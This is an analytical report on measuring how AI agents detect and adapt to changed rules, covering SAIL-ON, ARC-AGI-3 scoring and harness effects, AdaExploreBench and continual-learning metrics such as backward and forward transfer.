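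Before any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games, and the best rival won 63.6%. The table gives the results after each kind of change. Each rival column shows the best result from any other team, so the two rival figures in a row may come from different teams.

| Change | Agent detected | Agent won | Best rival detected | Best rival won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 20% | 58.4% |
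| Class, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 20% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 24% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 80% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 90% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 20% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 3% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 13% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 20% | 67.7% |

The agent correctly detected the hard representation changes in only 32% of trials, yet it won 82% of its games after them, more than under the ordinary rules. It detected a larger share of the hard class changes but won far fewer games after them. A rival won more of those games, at 43%, even though no rival detected more than 24% of the changes. Across the nine rows, the agent's detection rate and win rate have a correlation of only about 0.17. Nine rows are too few to rule out a link, but they show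 little sign of a strong one.

The agent's design may explain part of this. It looks one move ahead and values each possible position using current rents, prices and board layout, with few fixed constants. It reads some of these inputs directly from the game's data, so its decisions can change when a rent does, without a separate strategy for novelty.

In three of the nine rows, the agent won more often after the change than before. The changes may have made the game easier or hurt the opponents, which followed fixed strategies. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not report how a baseline agent did after each change, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the agent, which PTI would help to determine.

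Another team's agent compared the game it was playing with a stored map of the old rules. Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, report that it detected 73.8% of the hidden changes with no false alarms. When it missed a change, its win rate did not always fall, so some of those changes may not have called for a new strategy. Bad luck explains other misses. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), which covers a later Monopoly evaluation, notes that some changes can be detected only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. Because of the dice, an agent may never do so during an evaluation.

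### The Angry Birds competition

In 2021 the annual Angry Birds competition for AI agents added a novelty track. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes the rules and results. Six teams faced six hidden changes, two of each of the three older types, with ten trials per change. Each trial had 0 to 10 ordinary games followed by 40 changed ones. The organisers ranked the agents' reactions by total score on the changed games. They calculated a separate detection score by subtracting the number of changed games the agent needed to detect the change from 40, then multiplying the result by the share of trials it detected correctly. Reporting the change in the first changed game counted as needing one game.

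| Agent | Correctly detected trials | Games needed | Detection score | Game score (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 24.5 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 25.1 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 19.5 |

OpenMIND was the best detector but came fifth of six on game score. On the representation changes, which included turning the game upside down, it recognised the change in the first changed game of every trial. This earned it the maximum 39 points for detection, but it still came fifth on game score. BamBirds and Shiro detected almost nothing, but they appear to be the fastest detectors because the delay measure leaves out misses.

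BamBirds beat OpenMIND on game score even though it correctly detected the change in only 6% of trials. General skill at Angry Birds probably helped it, since it had won the ordinary competition in 2019 and the ranking did not compare agents with a baseline. BamBirds had the highest game score on the class changes, but it scored less than half as much as CIMARRON on the attribute and representation changes.

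The detection score also had a loophole. An agent that always reported a change at game 11 would have been correct in every trial, because no trial had more than 10 ordinary games. It would have needed at most 11 changed games and scored at least 29 for detection, above the winner's 26.3. The teams didn't know the settings, so they couldn't have planned this. But Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, in *OpenMIND*, report a milder version of the same effect in SAIL-ON's evaluations. When they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent, it raised fewer false alarms but also made fewer correct detections. If most games in a trial come after the change, a random alarm will often be right. Testers can guard against this by including longer ordinary stretches and trials with no change.

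Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment contains an even clearer case of detection without adaptation. The two agents faced the same severe change, and each took between eight and nine games to detect it. One detected it correctly in every trial and then performed almost three times as well as the baseline. The other detected it correctly in 84% of trials, but its reaction scores were all zero.

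### Smart homes

Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied SAIL-ON's method outside games in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*. Their agent has to work out what a person at home is doing, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. The data come from real homes and a program that generates similar data. Each trial lasts 200 days, and the change occurs between days 30 and 50. They tested OTACON, a system that looks for readings that are unlikely under its statistical model and retrains the agent when it finds a lasting shift. Each row of the table covers 90 trials.

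| Change | Correctly detected | Delay (days) | Overall NRP | PTI, first tenth | PTI, last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors come on | 17% | 103 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| The person's routine shifts | 94% | 14 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Data from another person | 90% | 7 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Sensors in one room fail | 17% | 95 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
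| Cold sets off motion sensors | 57% | 37 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| The person pretends to go out | 87% | 19 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Activities speed up | 22% | 48 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

OTACON detected extra sensors and failed sensors in only 17% of trials, yet its NRP was above 1 in both cases. The PTI figures show that the baseline did almost as well, so these changes barely mattered, and OTACON is designed to retrain only when performance has suffered. OTACON was also slightly ahead of the baseline before most changes because its developers had tuned it more. This head start can push NRP above 1 without any adaptation, as it helped agent B.

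The pattern was the opposite with visitors in the home. OTACON detected them within about a day. Its average performance never returned to the baseline's old level, but it was about 1.5 times as good as the baseline's under the new conditions. This was OTACON's worst result by NRP and its best by overall PTI.

Detection did matter for some of the other changes, because the evaluators didn't tell OTACON whether its answers were correct until it had reported a change. When cold weather set off the motion sensors, OTACON took 37 days on average to notice. It had no advantage over the baseline in the first 20 days but gained one later.

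In the same study, a common method that looks for rises in the error rate raised a false alarm in at least 76% of trials for every type of change, even after tuning. For the change involving visitors, its delay was zero days, but this figure is based on only the 2 trials out of 90 that it got right. A second method, which looks for shifts in the sensor data, did better than OTACON on the cold-weather change, detecting it correctly in 90% of trials against OTACON's 57%. On most other changes, it raised far more false alarms than OTACON did.

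Unexpectedly, performance fell further at first but recovered faster when the person pretended to go out more often each day. Holder, Eaves and colleagues suggest that more fake departures gave the system more examples to learn from.

### Why noticing and coping came apart

Holder and colleagues' main lesson from SAIL-ON is that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. The results above suggest several reasons. A robust agent can perform well without noticing the change, and an agent that learns continuously may adapt without reporting one. An agent may also detect the change but not know how to respond.

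Sometimes the best response to a rule change is to ignore it. Musliner and colleagues give an example from a version of Minecraft in which an axe reduces the effort needed to cut down trees. An agent that starts with an axe should use it, but one that starts with only the recipe shouldn't make an axe, because making it takes more effort than it can save in one game.

Holder and colleagues also found that working out what kind of change had occurred did not significantly help agents adapt. Musliner and colleagues had a similar experience with crude tactics that didn't require their agent to explain the change. The agent would avoid an action that kept failing, or clear away an unfamiliar object in its way. If an Angry Birds level had no visible pigs but the game wasn't over, it would shoot at anything. They also noticed that some random behaviour would have got the agent past certain obstacles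 without it detecting a change.

Detecting a change takes time and resources, so Holder and colleagues recommend that agents balance looking for changes against doing the task. How an agent can look for changes depends on the task. An agent in a game can try something and see what happens, while one that only classifies images has to ask for the correct labels.

Test design affects how informative a detection score is. In *NovPhy*, the Angry Birds testbed, the old solution to each task fails after the change. An agent has to adapt to succeed, but detection becomes trivial, because the agent only has to notice that its usual approach no longer works. *NovPhy* therefore focuses on adaptation and suggests measuring detection with separate tasks that the old solution still solves. People did far better than the 11 agents tested, and typically adapted faster than the agents that could adapt at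 all.

Detection can matter for safety even when it doesn't improve the agent's own performance. If the refund agent reports that the policy seems to have changed, the shop can step in before more customers get wrong decisions. SAIL-ON's reaction metrics don't count this benefit, so a tester who cares about it should report the detection metrics separately.

SAIL-ON's lesson may also not carry over to language models. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out long command-line tasks. Its software finds an assumption behind a successful run, such as where a resource is or how a tool behaves. It then changes the environment so that the assumption is false and checks that the task is still solvable. The agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause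 and revise their strategy.

In their tests of hidden rules, Wang and colleagues also found that models could often reason well from informative evidence but struggled to gather it and to recognise when old evidence no longer applied. Giving the models enough evidence raised their average performance by close to 10%.

Diagnosis seems to matter more in these tests than it did in SAIL-ON, possibly because a SAIL-ON agent has dozens of games in which to stumble on something that works, while an agent in the middle of a single long task has fewer attempts. The agent itself may also change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a human override or a model update can alter an agent's behaviour halfway through a task, so that it has to recheck its own assumptions.

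Singh and colleagues also showed that further training on changed environments helped agents adapt better to changes they had not trained on. The agents improved on the original tasks too, so some of the gain may come from greater general competence.

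## Scoring how quickly a system learns unfamiliar rules

SAIL-ON's agents had practised the ordinary versions of their games before the rules changed. A tester can also put a system into a game it has never seen and measure how much experience it needs to work out the rules. This is close to what Chollet meant by skill-acquisition efficiency. Learning speed matters in practice because the refund agent learns from decisions about real customers, and a slow learner gets more of those decisions wrong.

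*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an early measure of this kind. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team gave an agent several attempts at each unfamiliar task in a simulated 3D world. The world reset between attempts but the agent kept its memory, and the team measured how the agent's score on the last attempt rose with the number of attempts allowed. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a finer unit, counting single moves and comparing the total with the number that people needed.

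### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

Each game is a series of levels on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. On every turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the result. Nothing moves while the player is thinking. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

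The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, *a*, with a human count, *h*:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The overall score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

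The formula above applies the cap after squaring, whereas the paper's equation applies it before. Capping *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squaring it would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the same limit as the text, and the release notes for ARC Prize's testing software record an increase in the score cap from 100% to 115%.

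Here is an invented game with five levels, in which the agent fails the last one.

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | failed | 0% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The agent completed 80% of the levels, but its game score is 5.5 / 15, or 36.7%. Part of the difference comes from the weights, because the four completed levels carry only 10 of the 15 points, or 66.7%. Counting efficiency without squaring it would lower the score to 46.7%, and squaring it lowers the score by another 10 percentage points.

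### The choices behind the formula

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The drawback is that weak results bunch together near zero. An agent that finished only the first level of every six-level game, using twice as many actions as a person, would score 1.2%, which would look much like the 0% scored by an agent that finished no levels on a leaderboard.

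Later levels get more weight because they combine what the earlier ones introduced and because an agent can pass the first by luck. The completion limit stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. Without this limit, an agent that hit the cap on the first four levels of the example and failed the fifth would score 76.7% instead of 66.7%.

The cap keeps a single extreme result from dominating the average. Without it, if people need 20 actions on a level and an agent finds a loophole that takes 2, the squared ratio of 100 would count in full. But because the cap is above 100%, an agent can offset a weak level with strong ones and get a perfect score without matching people on every level. Suppose people needed 50 actions on level 5. An agent that hits the cap on levels 1 to 4 gets 100% for the game if it finishes level 5 in 59 actions or fewer.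 Under the paper's equation, it could take up to 83.

The human count is also less typical than it sounds, because it leaves out people who never completed the level. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who did by number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players' progress in a public game called wa30. Five finished all nine levels and the other five finished between five and eight, so the last level's baseline depends only on the first five. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% represents someone who completes every level about as efficiently as the typical person who solved it.

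momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the formula guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below them and hides superhuman play, which makes it "close to a binary metric". The last two complaints have some force. As the invented game shows, intermediate scores are possible, but the formula can't separate an agent that needs 10% fewer actions than people from one that needs half as many. ARC Prize has loosened the rules since launch. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, the baseline was originally the second-best person on each level, and the change to the median came on 14 April 2026, together with the higher cap.

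On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because long runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, since a level that takes five times as many actions earns only 4%. That is true of the level itself, but the agent also gets no points for any later level. Suppose an agent needs 110 actions on level 2 of the invented game, where people need 20, and matches people on every other level. It would score 87% without the limit and 6.7% with it. The official score would make an agent that is slow to understand a game but good at it afterwards look almost incapable of learning.

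The score counts a model's actions but not the reasoning between them. A model can write thousands of words, or run tools behind its developer's interface, before it presses a key. The score is therefore a poor guide to performance on a job where the situation changes while the agent is thinking. ARC Prize counts actions because it wanted a single measure that applies to both people and machines, and computing power has no obvious human equivalent. It reports cost separately. When GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, ARC Prize put the cost at about $26,000 for the 55 semi-private games, or roughly $475 a game. It had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

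ARC Prize also argues that counting actions covers risk, since an agent that makes fewer moves faces fewer hazards. This holds only if the moves are about equally dangerous. A refund agent uses one action whether it asks a customer an unnecessary question or pays out $10,000 by mistake. A safety measure would have to weight actions by the harm they can do, and the games offer no basis for such weights.

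### Eight months of results

ARC Prize ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with three hidden games. The winner, which scored 12.58%, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and concentrated on those. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen. Both relied on efficient search to find a win by chance. When the full test launched in March 2026 with different games, the four leading language models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

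The table shows how scores on the semi-private games changed over time. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and summarizes long histories so the model can keep using them.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
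| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the November scores of 97.7% and 100% without naming the setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the two models' scores under the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both November 2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only two setups, standard and adapter, so the higher scores must come from the adapter.

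Readers can easily compare scores from different setups by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The models' ranking can also depend on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup but loses to it with the adapter.

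Systems built for the test have improved as well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

Many other recent models still do badly, including some that are good at the older grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.8%. In the older puzzles, a system receives all the evidence at the start, while in the games it has to find the evidence and keep track of it over hundreds of moves.

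### How much of the score is memory

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers read the logs and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 frames at most, and some games run to hundreds.

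The researchers changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

At first ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September it has reported results from both setups, on the grounds that they measure different things. The standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

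GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the setup. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including off. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It did better there with reasoning off (35.2%) than on the low setting (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which it can carry forward.

Other harnesses give a model more than memory. The Duke University harness let the model run Python code to search its own history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model could therefore read the grids and operate the controls all along, but better access to its history wasn't enough for every game. With another harness, Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and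 uses it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 98.98% with two Claude models. They used only public games, and when a game scored below 80, they reran it with the second model and kept the higher result, which pushes the average up.

A score on this test measures a model and its harness together. A shop testing a refund agent should therefore give it the same memory it will have at work. If the agent will start each day with no history, a score from a setup that preserves its reasoning will overstate how fast it learns.

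### What the rapid rise says about the test

Part of the rise in scores is unrelated to learning. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize moved to an easier baseline and reworded the prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models. But the baseline change is far too small to explain the results. If the median player used 50% more actions than the second-best, the switch would multiply a slow agent's level scores by 2.25. That would raise a score of 0.5% to about 1.1%, whereas the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% even in the standard setup.

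The formula and the games probably made the rise look more sudden than the underlying improvement. ARC Prize found what it calls a binary-like pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to still need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. If a model either understands a game or doesn't, its overall score mostly reflects the share of games it understands. A moderate improvement in keeping track of evidence could then be enough for it to understand many more games at once.

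GPT-6 Astra appeared to learn as it played. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of planned moves. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Practice on similar games could also have contributed to these results.

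The test no longer ranks the best models well. In ARC Prize's results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are all within three points of a perfect score. Ying and colleagues' proposal for "novel games" anticipated this problem. It calls for suites of games whose underlying structure testers keep renewing, and for measures of how quickly a system forms a working model of each game. Action counts measure speed but give only indirect evidence of the working model, since an agent can win without being able to state the rules.

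The games also aren't designed to test whether an agent can give up a rule that used to be true, which the refund agent needs to do. Later levels add new elements, but the rules are deterministic. An agent that learns quickly and never doubts what it has learned could still get a perfect score.

### Rules that drift without notice

AdaExploreBench, the hidden-rule test by Wang and colleagues, is aimed at this gap. It has 256 test episodes, in which a model chooses among four actions ranging from mild to strong. For a refund agent, these might be approving a claim, asking for a receipt, sending the claim to a manager, or refusing it.

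The hidden rule belongs to one of four families. In the first, factors add up, so several weak reasons for refusal can amount to a strong one. In the second, all of a set of conditions must hold, and in the third, any one of them is enough. In the fourth, factors apply in order of priority. The model is told the four families but not which one applies, which factors count, or whether and when the rule will change. If the rule changes, it stays in the same family.

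Before each batch of real cases, the model can probe the rule by making up cases. Each probe returns what each of the four actions would have earned. After a real batch, the software shows the model its earnings, then removes the cases and the model's choices from view. A drop in earnings signals that something is wrong, but the model has to probe again to find out what.

Probes don't reduce the score, so the test doesn't measure learning speed in the way ARC-AGI-3 does. They also give the refund agent more information than it could get in a shop, where it couldn't compare the outcomes of approving, querying and refusing the same claim.

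The main score is calibrated accuracy, on which random choice scores 0. It gives partial credit for an action that is nearly as good as the best one. The last two columns measure how well the model identified the relevant factors and what had changed. They are based on the descriptions of the rule that the model gave before the change and at the end. Both scores fall if the model leaves out a correct item or adds a wrong one.

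| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Average probes | Factors identified | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 78.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 78.1% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 65.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 53.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 39.4% | 13.8% |
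| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 52.5% | 6.3% |

Wang and colleagues also report how often each model chose the single best action. This exact accuracy is 2 to 5 points above calibrated accuracy for the top three models and 8 to 22 points above it for the others. They conclude that weaker models make worse mistakes, which may be true, but much of the gap comes from how the two measures are scaled. Random choice finds the best of four actions 25% of the time and scores 0 on the calibrated scale, so the gap has to widen as a model approaches chance.

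Wang and colleagues changed one condition at a time to find out what held the models back. Removing the rule change raised the average score by 6.2 points and helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash most, by 14.7 points. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had hardly learned the first rule. GPT-6 Sol also barely gained, because it already handled a changing rule almost as well as a fixed one. Most of the 38 points it lacks therefore come from not fully learning hidden rules, whether or not they change.

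When the researchers instead left past cases and choices visible, the average score rose by 9.4 points. Six models improved, four of them by more than 15 points. Qwen3.8-27B did worse, and it also reduced its probing more than any other model. As with ARC-AGI-3, changing what a model could look back on made a large difference to its score. In this test, Wang and colleagues had deliberately withheld that information to see whether a model would look for evidence itself.

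### Recognising the change

The four most accurate models rank in the same order by accuracy as by how well they identified the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in first place, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in third, identified the relevant factors almost equally well, but Gemini was much better at saying what had changed, and its accuracy was 14 points higher. DeepSeek had probed more and had repeated more of its old probes after the change (an average of 16, against Gemini's 10), so it had plenty of opportunities to notice the change.

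Wang and colleagues infer that identifying the change is a better guide to performance than the amount of exploration. Their table supports this only for the leading models. Across all eight models, calibrated accuracy correlates almost equally with identifying the change (0.93) and with the number of probes (0.92). Below the top four, identification doesn't follow accuracy. GPT-6 Luna was nearly as accurate as Qwen3.8-27B but identified far less of the change.

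Even so, the result contrasts with SAIL-ON's lesson that performance after a change doesn't depend directly on detecting it. One reason may be that a SAIL-ON agent only had to signal that something had changed, while Wang and colleagues score whether a model can say what changed. A model that never worked out the first rule can't do that, so their measure also reflects how well the model learns rules in general.

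The tasks also differ. A robust agent could do well in SAIL-ON's games without noticing a change. In AdaExploreBench, the hidden rule determines which action is best, so a model that describes the rule correctly knows nearly everything it needs. The model can no longer see past cases, so it also has little chance of adjusting gradually by trial and error, as a SAIL-ON agent could.

The refund agent's situation shares features with both. The agent keeps a record of past decisions, so it might drift towards the new policy without detecting the change, but a policy is also a rule that it could in principle state. The model is not told that the rule has changed in any of Wang and colleagues' four settings. Adding a setting that announced the change without describing it would separate the performance lost by failing to detect the change from the performance lost by failing to work out the new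 rule.

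## Scoring learning over a sequence of tasks

An agent that works for months has to learn many things in turn, and learning one can make it worse at another. Suppose the refund agent learns to handle refunds, then late deliveries, then warranty claims. The shop needs to know how well it does all three jobs at the end, and whether it got worse at refunds while learning the other two. Researchers in continual learning call this loss "forgetting".

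### The table of scores

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed the scores that this field commonly uses. After each stage of training, a tester measures the system on every task, including tasks it has yet to learn. The table below shows invented results for the shop's agent, which chooses among four actions and so would get 25% right by guessing.

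| When tested | Refunds | Deliveries | Warranties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After learning refunds | 90% | 35% | 30% |
| After learning deliveries | 78% | 85% | 45% |
| After learning warranties | 70% | 80% | 88% |

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task *j* after training on task *i*, *T* the number of tasks, and $b_i$ the untrained system's score on task *i*. The three main scores are:

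$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row, (70 + 80 + 88) / 3, or 79.3%.

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in the agent's scores on earlier tasks between the time it learned each one and the end of the sequence. The score on refunds fell from 90% to 70% and the score on deliveries from 85% to 80%, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5) / 2, or −12.5 points. The formula leaves out warranties because the agent has had no chance to forget them. A positive figure would mean later learning had improved the earlier skills. Some papers instead report "forgetting", which is the same number with the sign reversed.

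Forward transfer (FWT) measures how much learning earlier tasks helps an agent with a new task before it trains on that task. Just before it started learning each task, the agent scored 35% on deliveries and 45% on warranties, compared with 25% for guessing. Its forward transfer is the average of those gains, (10 + 20) / 2, or 15 points.

Average accuracy alone can't reveal forgetting. An agent that learned the three tasks to 79%, 79% and 80% and forgot nothing would also average 79.3%. If two systems have similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato prefer the one with more transfer. But backward transfer is also misleading on its own, because a system that learns little has little to forget. In one of their experiments, each of 20 tasks was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A set of small networks, one for each task, forgot nothing but averaged only 56%. Their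 method, GEM, stores some old examples and avoids updates that would increase its errors on them. It averaged 86% and improved on the old tasks by 5 points.

The same experiment shows how much the order of training can hurt performance. An ordinary network trained on one task at a time, with five passes through each task's data, averaged 43% at the end, compared with 89% when all the data was shuffled together. Extra passes also made the forgetting worse. Backward transfer was −8 points with one pass through each task and −40 with five.

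Forward transfer also depends on the order of the tasks, because learning about deliveries might help with warranties but not the other way round. In *L2Explorer*, Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) warn that learning one task may not help a given learner with another, even if the two look similar to a person. A tester therefore needs to run the tasks in several orders.

### DARPA's lifelong-learning programme

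In 2018 DARPA started Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a programme to build systems that keep learning after release. Five groups worked in five domains: household robots, drones, road vehicles, exploration of a simulated 3D world, and the strategy game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the five metrics that the programme used in every domain. The programme's evaluators alternated blocks of learning with blocks of testing, during which the system couldn't update itself.

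| Metric | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | change in the score on a task since the system last trained on it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | score on an unlearned task after learning another, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | score on an old task after learning a new one, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | total score while learning, compared with a system that learns only that task | 1 |
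| Sample efficiency | best level reached and speed in reaching it, compared with a system that learns only that task | 1 |

The groups tested 18 configurations of their systems. Thirteen met the threshold for forward transfer, but only three met it for performance maintenance, which measures retention. Across all five metrics, the paper's text gives 52 of 90 results as meeting the threshold, while a table caption gives 45 of 85. The test statistics in the appendix put 49 of the 90 above the threshold at the usual 5% significance level. All three totals are a little over half.

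The contrast between three and thirteen partly reflects where the programme set its thresholds. The two counts match the number of configurations that scored significantly above the threshold, which for performance maintenance is 0, the score of a system that forgot nothing. A system with a perfect memory would therefore fail unless it also got better at old tasks while learning new ones. Baker and colleagues concede that their standard can be too harsh. Forgetting was still common, though. By the same statistics, 11 of the 18 configurations scored significantly below 0, and another four did not differ significantly from 0.

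### Faster learning, more forgetting

The sharpest trade-off appeared in the household domain. A team led by the University of Pennsylvania collected images from simulated robots wandering through homes. Its systems then learned to identify one set of objects after another, such as types of seating followed by plumbing fixtures. The team compared DF-CNN, which builds its networks from components that the tasks share, with META-KFO, which uses meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks quickly).

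| System | Sample efficiency | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-CNN | 1.61 | −0.4 | 1.01 |
| META-KFO | 3.40 | −20.8 | 1.00 |

META-KFO learned about twice as efficiently as DF-CNN but forgot far more, and how much it forgot varied widely from run to run. The group decided to continue with DF-CNN because it was more stable.

Forward transfer doesn't capture how META-KFO speeds up learning. The programme measured forward transfer before the system had seen any data from the new task, and META-KFO only speeds up learning once the data arrive. Testers who care about learning speed should use a direct measure of it, such as sample efficiency.

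Across the whole programme the trade-off was much weaker. Performance maintenance had a correlation of −0.25 with sample efficiency and 0.06 with forward transfer, and the second is indistinguishable from zero. These correlations give little support to Baker and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the contrast between three and thirteen to the tension between keeping old knowledge and staying flexible.

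Protecting old knowledge more strongly doesn't always help a system keep it, either. The road-vehicle system's developers cut the strength of this protection to a tenth of its usual level in a test where each task came back several times in short blocks. Average performance maintenance rose from −2.7 to 0.3, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, while sample efficiency fell by half. They had predicted that strong protection would preserve half-learned skills, which would then interfere when the task returned.

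### Why the programme dropped its recovery metric

L2M also tried to score recovery. After each drop in performance, the evaluators counted how many learning experiences the system needed to get back to its earlier level. They fitted a straight line to these recovery times over the system's life. A downward slope would mean the system recovered faster as it gained experience.

Some systems never recovered enough to have a recovery time. Suppose the refund agent needs 40, 30 and 20 requests to recover from its first three policy changes and never recovers from the fourth. A line through the three recorded times slopes steeply down, so the agent appears to be getting better at recovering even though it failed to recover from the latest change. SAIL-ON's detection delay has a similar flaw because it leaves out the changes that an agent misses.

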